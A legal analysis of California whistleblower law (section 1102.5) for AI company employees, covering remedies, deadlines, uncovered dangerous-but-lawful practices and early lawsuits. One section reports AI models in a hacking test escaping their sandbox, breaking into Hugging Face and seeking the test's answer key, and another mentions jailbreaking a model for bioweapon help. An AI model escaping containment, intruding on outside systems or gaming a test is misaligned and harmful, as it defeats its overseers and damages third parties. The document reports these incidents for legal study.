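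If the company closes a whistleblower's entire team, the dismissal of colleagues who reported nothing supports its defense that it would have dismissed her anyway. She would then need evidence that her report was one reason for closing the team, or that the company found new jobs for her colleagues but not for her. Timing could also help her, because a plan to close the team next year does not by itself show that the company would have dismissed her this month.

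## What can an employee recover, and how is a claim brought?

An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover what the retaliation cost her, and for a well-paid AI engineer that could exceed $1 million. Section 1102.5 itself provides only for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and attorney's fees. The other remedies come from elsewhere in California law:

| Remedy | Legal source |
|---|---|
| Lost pay and benefits | Labor Code section 1105 |
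| Emotional distress | Labor Code section 1105 |
| Punitive damages | Civil Code section 3294 |
| Reinstatement | Labor Code section 98.7, or a court's general powers |
| Early injunction | Labor Code sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 |
| Civil penalty | Labor Code section 1102.5(f) |
| Attorney's fees | Labor Code section 1102.5(j) |

### Damages

Under section 1105, nothing in the chapter prevents an injured employee from recovering damages from her employer. This wording creates a remedy only indirectly, but in 2000 a California appeals court accepted in *Gardenhire v. Housing Authority* that employees could sue for damages under section 1102.5. The employer owes these damages in addition to the penalty, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

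Damages cover the salary, bonuses and benefits the employee lost before trial, and future losses if she will probably keep earning less. They also cover emotional distress caused by the dismissal, such as anxiety or insomnia. She has to make reasonable efforts to find comparable work, and the company can subtract what she earned in a new job, or what it proves she could have earned.

Punitive damages are much harder to get. The employee must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. If the employer is a corporation, she must also tie that conduct to an officer, a director or a "managing agent", someone with real discretion over company policy. A vice president of research at an AI company would probably qualify, but the leader of a five-person team probably would not.

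Ryan Lokker, a Walmart employee, lost his claim for punitive damages because he could not show that his store manager knew about his complaint. He had written to Walmart's corporate office about how the store handled cold goods. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Lokker v. Walmart Inc* (2025), the manager testified that he had not heard about the complaint before Lokker lost his job, and Lokker had written that he was not sure the manager knew. On appeal, Lokker pointed to internal logs suggesting that Walmart had referred his complaints to the manager, but the court refused to consider them because he had not presented them to the trial judge. Lokker sought these damages through a related claim for wrongful termination, but the same problem could arise for an AI engineer who reports to a hotline and never finds out who read her report.

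### Reinstatement and early court orders

A court or the Labor Commissioner can order a company to give an employee her job back. Courts are often reluctant to do this when the two sides no longer trust each other, and may award future pay instead. For a safety researcher, money may be a poor substitute, because she may be unable to continue the same work without access to the company's models.

Section 1102.61 lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order while her case is pending. Under section 1102.62, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer violated section 1102.5. It must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in effect if the employer appeals.

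This standard favors employees, because a court deciding on an ordinary preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more harm. An early order could keep an engineer on the payroll, and perhaps keep her equity vesting, during a case that lasts years. But the order does not protect her from discipline for something unrelated to her report.

The Labor Commissioner can seek a similar order before finishing an investigation. CalChamber's *Protection for Reporting Labor Code Violations*, a guide from the state's chamber of commerce, says an employer that willfully refuses to reinstate someone faces a penalty of up to $100 a day, capped at $20,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

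### The civil penalty

Under the current California Labor Code, any employer that retaliates is liable for up to $10,000 "per employee for each violation", payable to the employee who suffered the retaliation. The text in force before January 2024, reproduced in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), covered fewer kinds of employer and did not name a recipient. Some later guides, including Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), still follow the old text.

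The Labor Commissioner sets the penalty in cases the office investigates. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *RCI Penalty Assessment Final Text of Regulations*, the penalty for each violation will generally be the full $10,000 per affected employee. If the employer argues for less, the Commissioner considers the type of violation, the economic or mental harm to the employee, and any chilling effect on her coworkers. When more than one party is liable for a penalty, each is responsible for all of it.

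A company can violate subdivision (a) just by having a confidentiality rule that forbids protected reports, but under the 2024 wording the penalty goes to "the employee who was retaliated against". If the company has not retaliated against anyone, it is unclear who would receive the penalty.

Section 1103 also makes a violation a misdemeanor. An individual faces up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a corporation faces a fine of up to $5,000. A prosecutor would have to bring the case, and the employee would not receive the fine. The section covers persons as well as employers, so in theory a prosecutor could charge an executive whom the employee cannot sue.

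### *Gjovik v. Apple*

An employee may also be able to collect the $10,000 in her own lawsuit, without the Labor Commissioner, but this is less certain. *Gjovik v. Apple*, a federal case in Northern California, offers some support for it. Ashley Gjovik worked at Apple from 2015 and complained to managers and government agencies about environmental safety at her office, which stood on a contaminated site, and about other matters. Apple fired her in September 2021. She sued two years later, representing herself, and asked for the penalty among other things.

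The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) quotes a passage that lists a civil penalty and damages as remedies for a violation of section 1102.5. Apple, the defendant, argued that Gjovik had asked for the penalty too late under a California law that gives people one year to sue for a penalty if the action belongs "to an individual, or to an individual and the state".

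In February 2025, the judge let Gjovik's whistleblower claim against Apple proceed after earlier finding it outside the one-year limit, according to a Bloomberg Law report reprinted in Gjovik's *Decision & Order in Gjovik v Apple* (2025). He decided that her pursuit of remedies with the state's Department of Industrial Relations had given Apple enough notice of her claims to pause the deadline, which is known as equitable tolling.

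This only modestly supports an individual's right to the penalty. In arguing about the deadline, Apple assumed that she could sue for the penalty, so the parties did not contest that point there. The case also concerns a 2021 dismissal, under the old text.

The current text gives the penalty to the employee, which supports letting her seek it in her own lawsuit. An employer can answer that subdivision (f) mentions only the Labor Commissioner in explaining how to set the amount. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *RCI Penalty Proposed Regulatory Text*, an earlier draft of the penalty regulations, also covered a court setting the amount "in a civil action". The final version omits this, perhaps only because the department does not regulate courts. An employee can avoid most of this uncertainty by also filing a complaint with the Commissioner.

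### What an AI engineer might recover

Suppose an AI company fires an engineer for a protected report. She earns $300,000 a year, her benefits are worth $40,000, and she has $1.2 million in equity that would have vested over the next three years. She is out of work for a year. Her next job matches her old salary and benefits but gives her only $150,000 a year in equity. A jury finds for her and awards $200,000 for emotional distress:

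| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits lost over one year | $340,000 |
| Equity that would have vested over three years | $1,200,000 |
| Equity from the new job over the last two of those years | −$300,000 |
| Emotional distress | $200,000 |
| Civil penalty | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,450,000** |

The penalty is less than 1 percent of the total. The equity is by far the largest item and the easiest to dispute. A private company's shares have no market price, so the two sides may value them very differently. The company could also argue that she would have left, or lost her job in a layoff, before all the equity vested. If the jury thinks she would have stayed only one more year, her award falls by $500,000.

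The company may also have to pay her attorney's fees, which can be substantial. The deputy in *Lampkin* won $400,000 in fees but lost them on appeal. The prospect of recovering fees can make it much easier to find a lawyer.

Awards in *Contreras*, *Nejadian*, *Bennett* and *Carter* ranged from under $200,000 to almost $1.2 million, but appeals courts upheld only the verdict in *Contreras*. Disputed verdicts are more likely to reach an appeals court, so these four cases are weak evidence of how often employees keep what a jury awards them.

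### Whether the remedies deter retaliation

The Institute for Law & AI calls the $10,000 penalty "meagre" and concludes that it will not deter a large developer from retaliating. The institute compares the penalty with SB 53's fines of up to $1 million for other violations, and with the revenue of the large frontier developers the act covers, which is more than $500 million a year. A $10,000 penalty is 0.002 percent of $500 million.

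It also gives the best reply, which is that a whistleblower can sue for damages and an injunction. In the engineer's case, damages raise the cost of retaliation from $10,000 to about $1.45 million. Unvested shares usually go back to the company when an employee leaves, so without damages it could pay the penalty and still have a net gain of more than $1 million from firing her.

Even so, $1.45 million is about 0.3 percent of $500 million, and the largest AI developers earn far more than that. The money alone probably would not stop an executive determined to silence someone before a major product launch. The executive might worry more about a lawsuit that forces the company to hand over internal messages, or an early court order reinstating the engineer. Both threats depend on an employee willing to sue and a claim strong enough to be credible.

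### Two ways to bring a claim

An employee can file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner, sue in court, or do both. Before 2014, courts disagreed about whether employees had to go to the state first. Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)* explains that the Legislature resolved the disagreement by adding section 244 to the Labor Code and amending section 98.7, so that they could go straight to court.

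An employee files a complaint with the Labor Commissioner by submitting a form. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* advises employees to attach copies of their documents and keep the originals. An investigator then looks into the complaint. If the Commissioner finds a violation and issues a citation, the California Labor Code's *Section 98.74* (2022) requires the citation to state the wages and penalties due and include appropriate relief. An employee who loses has 15 days from receiving the decision to appeal to the department's director. According to the department, an employer that loses has 30 days to comply and cannot appeal to the director. It can, however, contest a citation under a separate procedure.

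An employee can file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner without a lawyer, which makes this route attractive to someone with modest losses. But the Commissioner had been dismissing about nine in ten retaliation complaints, according to figures legislators considered in 2023. An engineer with $1 million at stake would probably do better in court, where she can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and ask a jury for emotional distress damages.

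A lawsuit must be more precise than a report to a manager. Gjovik alleged that she had reported violations of several environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act, but for some of them she cited no specific provision. The judge dismissed those parts of her claim because Apple needed to know which provisions she meant. He also dismissed the part about an app that she said invaded employees' privacy, because she said only that she had complained to "Apple management". An AI engineer who sues over undeleted user data should therefore cite the specific provision on deletion and name the manager she told.

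The deadlines depend on what she wants:

| Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | One year from the retaliation |
| Lawsuit for the civil penalty | Probably one year |
| Lawsuit for wrongful termination in violation of public policy | Two years |
| Lawsuit for damages under section 1102.5 | Probably three years |

An employee has one year to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Commissioner, and the California Labor Code's *Section 98.7* (2024) allows an extension for good cause. The deadline was six months before the change described in California Workplace Law Blog's *Governor Signs Legislation Extending Period to File a Discrimination or Retaliation Complaint* (2020).

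The deadline for damages was the other issue in Lokker's case. The trial judge had applied the one-year limit for penalties to his whole whistleblower claim and dismissed it. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that damages compensate an employee while penalties punish an employer, so each can have its own deadline. It did not specify the deadline for damages, but the most likely one is three years, which California generally allows for claims created by statute. The decision is not binding precedent, so suing within a year is safer. A complaint to the state may pause the deadline, as it did for Gjovik, but relying on that is risky.

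### Arbitration

An employee who has signed an arbitration agreement may not get a public trial. If the agreement covers her claim, the company can ask a court to send it to an arbitrator, who applies the same law but without a jury and usually in private. Courts can rarely overturn the result. Employers have to pay their arbitration fees on time, but Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor Employment Update* (2025) reports that they no longer automatically lose the right to arbitrate if they pay late. The agreement does not bind the Labor Commissioner, so the employee can still file a complaint with that office.

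### No reward for information

Section 1102.5 compensates employees for retaliation but does not reward them for reporting. If an engineer's report leads to a $100 million fine and her company does not retaliate against her, she receives nothing under the section. The SEC, by contrast, pays eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when its sanctions exceed $1 million.

California's False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the state and local governments, also offers more than section 1102.5. A person who sues under it on the government's behalf can receive a share of what the government recovers. If her employer retaliates, California *Government Code section 12653* entitles her to reinstatement and twice her lost pay, with interest. The section also covers contractors. An engineer who learns that her company lied to a state agency to sell it an AI system should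 also consider a claim under the act.

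## Does section 1102.5 protect warnings about AI practices that are dangerous but lawful?

The Institute for Law & AI uses a hypothetical case to explain the most important gap in section 1102.5. An AI company's safety tests show that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), its new model can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing her for the warning.

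Subdivision (b) protects an employee's report only if she reasonably believes that someone has broken the law. Her belief that a model is dangerous is not enough by itself, even if her test results prove it and the model could help kill thousands of people. A report that the company underpaid a cleaner would qualify, because it alleges a violation of wage law.

The other main prohibitions have the same limit. Subdivision (c) does not protect her if she refuses to sign off on the release, because signing off would not result in a violation. Subdivision (a) does not stop the company from forbidding her by policy to tell an agency about the test results, because it protects only disclosures of suspected violations.

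Still, AI companies must obey many laws that have nothing to do with AI, and a dangerous practice may break one of them. The gap matters less if the employee can identify a specific statute, rule or regulation that she reasonably believes someone broke.

### Releasing a dangerous model

Existing weapons laws are a poor fit for the bioweapon example. A federal criminal law prohibits distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people has no such intention. Its tests may show that the model could help a terrorist, but they don't show that any particular user is one.

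SB 53 may help at the largest frontier developers, which now have to follow their own published safety frameworks. Releasing a model with this capability breaks the law if the company's framework rules it out, but probably doesn't if the framework leaves the decision to executives.

An OpenAI employee might also argue that a reckless release violates the law on charities. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company's board after the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that they said safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. The employee could cite that statement as the reason for her belief, much as Contreras relied on what a deputy labor commissioner had told him. But a charitable mission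 does not specify which models are too dangerous to release, and the argument does not help employees at companies without a charitable mission.

Failing these, the tester has to fall back on two very general California laws, which cover unfair business practices and carelessness.

### Cutting safety tests short

The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that OpenAI compressed testing of GPT-4o, its 2024 model, into one week. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" to meet the launch date and that this was not the best way to do it. A White House spokeswoman responded by citing leading companies' voluntary commitments on testing.

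Those commitments were not law. No general American statute required a developer to test a model before release or specified how long testing had to last. An employee who objected to the one-week schedule would have been disagreeing with management about how careful to be, and section 1102.5 does not protect that kind of disagreement.

Since January 2026, an employee at one of the largest developers has been able to compare the company's testing with its published framework. A dispute reported by Fortune (2026) shows that this comparison can be uncertain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

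That admission would help an employee who had made the same complaint internally. Her reading of the framework would have to be reasonable but not necessarily correct, and a company that has conceded the text is ambiguous would have trouble arguing that her reading is unreasonable.

A rushed schedule is weak evidence of a violation. One week of testing may be enough if the company promised only "rigorous" evaluation in its framework. But if the company promised a particular test and the team skipped it to save time, the employee should report the skipped test as well as the rushed schedule.

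### False claims about safety

A company is much more likely to break the law by lying about a danger than by creating it. California's unfair competition law prohibits fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising, and federal law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Securities law prohibits public companies, and private companies that sell shares, from lying to investors about anything important to their decision.

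In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, the law professor Geoffrey Rapp says that an employee whose company lies to investors about the risks of its AI might have some protection for reporting the fraud, even if she has none for reporting the catastrophic risk itself. Rapp was discussing federal whistleblower law, but the same is true under section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal securities statutes.

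At least one state has used consumer law against an AI developer in this way. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit alleging that OpenAI and Sam Altman marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. These are only allegations, but they help an employee show that it is reasonable to believe such concealment is unlawful. Section 1102.5 refers to a "state" statute without specifying California, though a Bay Area employee would be wiser to cite California's consumer laws.

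To report deception, the tester in the bioweapon example needs a company statement that is false or misleading. "Our model is safe" may be only opinion or sales talk, but the company's records can disprove a factual claim such as "No tester obtained useful help with a pathogen." If the company had made that claim to customers, she could report the deception to the state Attorney General. She would have to describe the test results to explain why the claim was false, so the government would also learn about the danger. If the company had said nothing about its tests, she might have no deception to report, and therefore less protection.

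### An AI agent that breaks into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment connected to the outside world only through third-party software. On July 9, the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face and carried out about 17,000 actions there, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

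Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that the company blamed the models' internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests.

A person who knowingly did what these models did would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. When an AI agent does it, the difficulty is intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers how a court might treat the person or company that deployed the agent:

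- If a user tells the agent to hack someone, the user's intent is clear and the agent is just a tool.
- If a user gives a vague goal to an agent with strong hacking skills, a court may consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable, or whether the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked.
- If the agent does something that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, criminal intent will be hard to prove.

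Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by relying on a provision of the act that applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the internet could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage element. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI seems to have meant its models to stay inside the test environment.

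Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the access, not the damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case in which Porsche remotely updated the software in a customer's car and caused unintended damage. Like Morris, Porsche had deliberately sent its code to someone else's machine.

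A whistleblower would not have to overcome this problem as prosecutors would, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the intrusion violated the law. No court has ruled that it didn't. Lawyers at two firms treat liability as an open question, and a prominent security expert thinks the case for charges is obvious. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a multistate letter to OpenAI, called the incident a hacking intrusion meant to steal an answer key. An engineer who reported it to a manager or an agency as a suspected crime would probably meet the standard.

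An engineer who warned before the breakout that the test environment had a hole in it would be in a much weaker position, because she would be describing a danger and nobody would yet have accessed anything. But Alston & Bird note that evidence of ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could help prove a company's intent, so if her managers disregard her and an agent escapes, she will have better grounds for reporting a crime the next time she speaks up.

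Civil law may be easier to apply to AI agents. The hacking statute also lets victims sue, and Amazon used it against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to Amazon accounts with customers' permission. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, mainly because the agent had allegedly kept visiting after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Whether a person had directed each visit mattered little. By July 2026, the injunction was on hold during an appeal. A California law also generally bars civil defendants from escaping liability just because an AI system acted autonomously. That law removes a defense but does not prohibit hacking, so an employee would do better to cite the hacking statutes.

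### Training on pirated books

Section 1102.5 probably protects an employee who reports pirated training data more clearly than one who reports any of the dangerous practices above, even though piracy threatens authors' incomes rather than anyone's life. Copying a book without permission normally violates the Copyright Act, a federal statute. An engineer who finds a folder of pirated novels in the training data can point to both the law and the files.

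The company's best defense is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court might decide that fair use excuses the training but not the downloading of pirated copies, so she should report where the files came from as well as what the company did with them. If she reasonably believed the company broke the law, section 1102.5 protects her even if fair use excuses both.

Gantt mentions Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI and then accused it in a newspaper of violating copyright law. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports to the press. If he had made the same accusation to a manager while he worked there, it would have had a good chance of protection.

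The tester in the bioweapon example would therefore be better protected for reporting that the company trained the model on stolen biology textbooks than for reporting what the model learned from them.

### Broken promises and European law

In 2024, OpenAI promised not to release a new model that crossed the "Medium" risk threshold in its safety framework until it had added enough safeguards to bring the risk back down. An employee who saw the company break such a promise could not base a section 1102.5 claim on the broken promise alone. The best law for her to cite is usually the ban on deceptive business practices. She would have a good argument if the company secretly dropped the promise but kept advertising it, and a very weak one if the company announced the change.

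The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of powerful models, but section 1102.5 covers only reports of violations of American law. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* points out that most of the AI companies concerned already have to comply with the EU's whistleblowing directive in Europe. The directive protects suppliers, shareholders and outside evaluators as well as employees, but it does not give an engineer in San Francisco a claim in a California court.

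An employee should look for an American law that the same facts would violate. If the company gave a European regulator one set of test results and its American investors a more flattering set, she can report what it told investors as suspected securities fraud.

### The situations compared

| Situation | Best underlying law | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that could help make a bioweapon | SB 53, if the company's framework rules out the release | The company writes the framework |
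| Cutting tests short | SB 53, if the framework promises the tests | The wording may be vague, and speed alone is not a violation |
| False claims about safety | Consumer protection, unfair competition or securities law | The company must have said something false or misleading |
| An agent that breaks into outside systems | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The company may not have intended the access |
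| Training on pirated books | Copyright Act | Fair use may excuse some of the copying |
| Breaking a voluntary commitment | Law against deceptive practices | An honest change of policy may deceive nobody |
| Breaking EU law | An American law that the same facts violate | There may not be one |

### Whether "unfair" practices count

The unfair competition law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. In 1999, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, the California Supreme Court said that a practice can be unfair even if no other law specifically forbids it. Because the unfair competition law is a state statute, an employee could argue that an unfair practice violates a state statute even when it is otherwise lawful. The tester could say that releasing a model that helps people make bioweapons is unfair, so she reported a violation.

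Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its harm against the company's reasons for it. The employee's argument looks strong under that test. Other courts require the practice to violate a policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation, so she would have to find another law that contains such a policy. The California Supreme Court has not settled which test applies in consumer cases.

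The bigger problem with the argument is that an employee can describe almost any harmful decision as unfair, including a price increase or a badly designed product. If that were enough, the violation-of-law requirement would exclude very little. Liu relied on that requirement in *Kolla's* to address the concern that ordinary workplace disputes would become whistleblower cases, so the California Supreme Court seems unlikely to interpret it so loosely.

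The Federal Trade Commission Act may provide a stronger basis for a claim because it defines an unfair practice. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The words "likely to cause" help an employee who reports a danger before it has hurt anyone. But the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model, so the company could argue that they were not injured as consumers.

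California's appellate courts do not appear to have decided whether a whistleblower can rely on a ban on "unfair" practices as the underlying law for her claim. The argument would probably work best where a regulator has already treated similar conduct as unfair, because the employee could then cite something more definite than her own sense of fairness.

### Whether carelessness is a violation

Negligence law comes mostly from court decisions, but California also has a statute on it. Since 1872, section 1714 of the Civil Code has made everyone responsible for injuries they cause others through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". An employee could argue that a company breaches this duty by releasing a model it knows could help kill people.

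A company would answer that section 1714 makes people pay for injuries but does not forbid carelessness in itself. Someone who drives badly and hits nobody owes nothing under it. In the bioweapon example, nobody has been injured when the tester makes her report, so it is hard to identify a violation. Section 1714 also does not specify what ordinary care requires. A jury usually decides that after an accident, but a whistleblower is supposed to compare what she saw with a rule that already exists.

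No appellate court seems to have ruled on this use of section 1714, but the result in *Carter* counts against it. The court found no violation of a statute, rule or regulation, even though the coach's advice was at least arguably careless and a student became ill.

An employee has a stronger argument if the product has already hurt someone. If she reports that users have died and that managers had ignored a known fault, she is describing an injury as well as a risk. A court might still treat negligence as grounds for damages rather than a violation of law. She would do better to rely on a consumer protection or product safety statute if one applies.

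### Whether a reasonable mistake is enough

*Contreras* protects employees who reasonably misunderstand a law but, as Manatt notes, not those who rely on a law that doesn't exist. The tester might honestly believe, as many people probably would, that it is illegal to release a product that helps people make bioweapons. For the decision to help her, she still needs an actual law that she could reasonably have misread.

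Section 1102.5 can protect an employee who warns about a dangerous but lawful release if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is illegal. An SB 53 framework with unclear wording would be enough to give her reasonable cause. The federal law on weapons information might also be enough, if she is not a lawyer and did not know that it requires intent. An email from a state official saying that the release might break the law would strengthen her case even more.

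Many AI safety staff have a particular problem here because they know a lot about AI policy. A researcher who has complained in public that no law regulates these risks will struggle to persuade a jury that she thought the release was illegal. The company could also show her a legal memo before the launch explaining why the release is lawful. If the memo is sound, she will find it harder to hold a reasonable belief that the release is illegal.

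Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer quoted by TechTarget, thinks the public policy exception to at-will employment should cover an employee with a valid concern that an AI system could have a catastrophic impact, even without proof of a violation. This seems too optimistic for California, where courts require the public policy to come from a constitutional provision, statute or regulation. Carter relied mainly on this exception and lost, even though a student had been hurt.

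### Danger to workers and danger to the public

California law protects people who report dangers at work. The state's official notice lists unsafe working conditions as something a whistleblower may report, separately from violations of statutes and regulations, but only "with reference to employee safety or health".

California workplace safety law requires every employer to provide a safe and healthful workplace, so a serious hazard to employees will usually violate the law. Section 6310 of the Labor Code also forbids retaliation against employees who make genuine complaints about unsafe conditions or practices in their own workplace. An AI company's employees could rely on these laws when reporting a robot that might injure the engineers testing it, or possibly a job that requires people to review violent images all day without support.

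No comparable statute requires AI developers to keep their models safe for everyone else. For example, a laboratory technician might be checking whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen are accurate. She can report a broken ventilated cabinet meant to contain the pathogen as a workplace hazard, but workplace safety law does not protect a report that the instructions are accurate and the company plans to release the model, although the model could endanger far more people than the cabinet.

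An employee might argue that a released pathogen would also endanger her coworkers. That argument would probably fail, because they would face the danger as members of the public and not through their work.

### Whether the limit is a defect

The Institute for Law & AI thinks the law should obviously protect the tester in the bioweapon example if she tells the government through proper channels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, identifies a similar gap, since a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. The report suggests that legislators consider protecting a broader range of disclosures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed this suggestion because legislators can't easily predict AI risks and write rules for them in advance.

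One reply is that the gap is in AI law, not in whistleblower law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, observes that ordinary whistleblower protections would cover reports of illegal activity once regulation specified what was illegal. On this view, legislators who think a release is too dangerous should ban it, and section 1102.5 would then protect employees who reported it. But the proposal adds that the novel risks of AI may still require more protection. Legislators also need to know that a practice is dangerous before they can ban it, and current law doesn't protect the employees who would have to tell them.

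The strongest reason for keeping the limit is certainty. A judge can compare the facts of a suspected violation with a legal text, whereas a report of danger may depend on a forecast about which experts disagree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the nature and timing of AI risks may be so hard to determine that an employee could struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger". It also discusses a looser standard that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. That would solve the employee's problem of proof, but it might protect almost any disclosure by someone sufficiently worried about AI.

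However, the current rule is less certain than it looks. The tester knows how dangerous the model is because her job was to measure that, but to know whether section 1102.5 protects her, she has to search thousands of statutes and regulations for one that the release might violate.

Other laws use danger-based standards. Illinois protects disclosures by employees who believe in good faith that their employer is creating a "substantial and specific danger" to workers or to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects most federal employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing evidence of such a danger to public health or safety. The federal standard has applied for decades, which suggests that courts can apply it, though government agencies do not face the same commercial pressures as AI companies.

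Employers could also object that a danger-based rule would expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI shares that concern, and adds that an overly broad law might make the public less safe if someone published details of a dangerous capability that attackers could reproduce. The institute proposes protecting these reports only when employees send them to a designated government office that can keep them secure. That would be narrower than adding the word "danger" to section 1102.5, which also covers reports to managers and to any government agency.

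A broad standard could also protect every policy dispute. People at AI companies often argue about how much risk is acceptable, and each argument about a launch could become a potential lawsuit. The words "substantial and specific" should exclude most of these disputes. For example, a tester who says that a named model gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen has identified a specific danger, while a researcher who says that the company is moving too fast has not.

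Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue against a compromise that would protect reports of danger only if the company has also broken its own safety policy. Under that rule, they argue, a company with strict safety policies would give its employees more to report, so it would have a reason to weaken them. Bullock and Arnold recommend judging how serious and likely the danger is instead. The same incentive exists under any law that holds a company to a framework it wrote for itself.

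A danger-based rule could also cover harms well short of a catastrophe. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a model causes users to form emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress, would protect a report that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger of that kind.

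*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests that legislators might expand whistleblower programs gradually, because a very generous program could give AI companies an excuse to resist other safeguards, such as audits. A sensible first step would be to protect employees who confidentially report specific, documented dangers to a government office. This would cover the tester in the bioweapon example without protecting every employee who thinks a launch is premature.

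## What have AI employees' lawsuits under section 1102.5 shown so far?

At least three employees have sued AI companies under section 1102.5 after objecting to how those companies built or described their AI. Satrajit Chatterjee accused Google of exaggerating what its AI could do. Robert Gruendel warned Figure AI that its robots could fracture someone's skull. Devin Kim warned xAI that its chatbot was racially biased and might help people make weapons. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of the companies retaliated. Most of the public evidence comes from the employees' complaints, so it covers only their side.

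The complaints are still informative because each employee had to connect his warnings to laws he thought the company was breaking, and some of those laws fit his warnings much better than others.

### *Chatterjee v. Google*

Chatterjee joined Google's research division in 2018 as a senior engineering manager. Part of his job was to judge whether a project called Morpheus had commercial potential. Morpheus used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide where to place the components of a computer chip. In a paper released in April 2020, its researchers claimed that the method could match or beat human experts in under six hours. The journal *Nature* published a version of the paper in June 2021.

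Bohm Law Group's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which Chatterjee signed under penalty of perjury, alleges that his team's experiments did not support this claim and that older methods and commercial tools often did as well or better. It also alleges that the Morpheus researchers tuned their method separately for each chip design but left rival products on default settings. When one rival tool failed to finish more than a third of its runs, they allegedly counted the unfinished runs as wins for Morpheus.

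Exaggerating a scientific result does not in itself break the law, so Chatterjee had to explain why he thought it was fraud. He gives three reasons:

- **A business partner.** Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a firm that the complaint calls Company S. Chatterjee feared that the firm would sign because it wrongly believed that Google had a revolutionary technology.
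- **Shareholders.** Investors follow Google's research, so false results could inflate the share price of its parent company, Alphabet.
- **Broken promises.** Google had told investors, in its AI principles and code of conduct, that it would uphold high scientific and ethical standards.

The argument about Company S looks the strongest, because it involves an identifiable victim, a sum of money and particular statements. The argument about broken promises is probably the weakest, because courts often treat a company's general statements about its high standards as too vague to mislead an investor. It still shows how an employee can try to present a broken voluntary commitment as a suspected violation.

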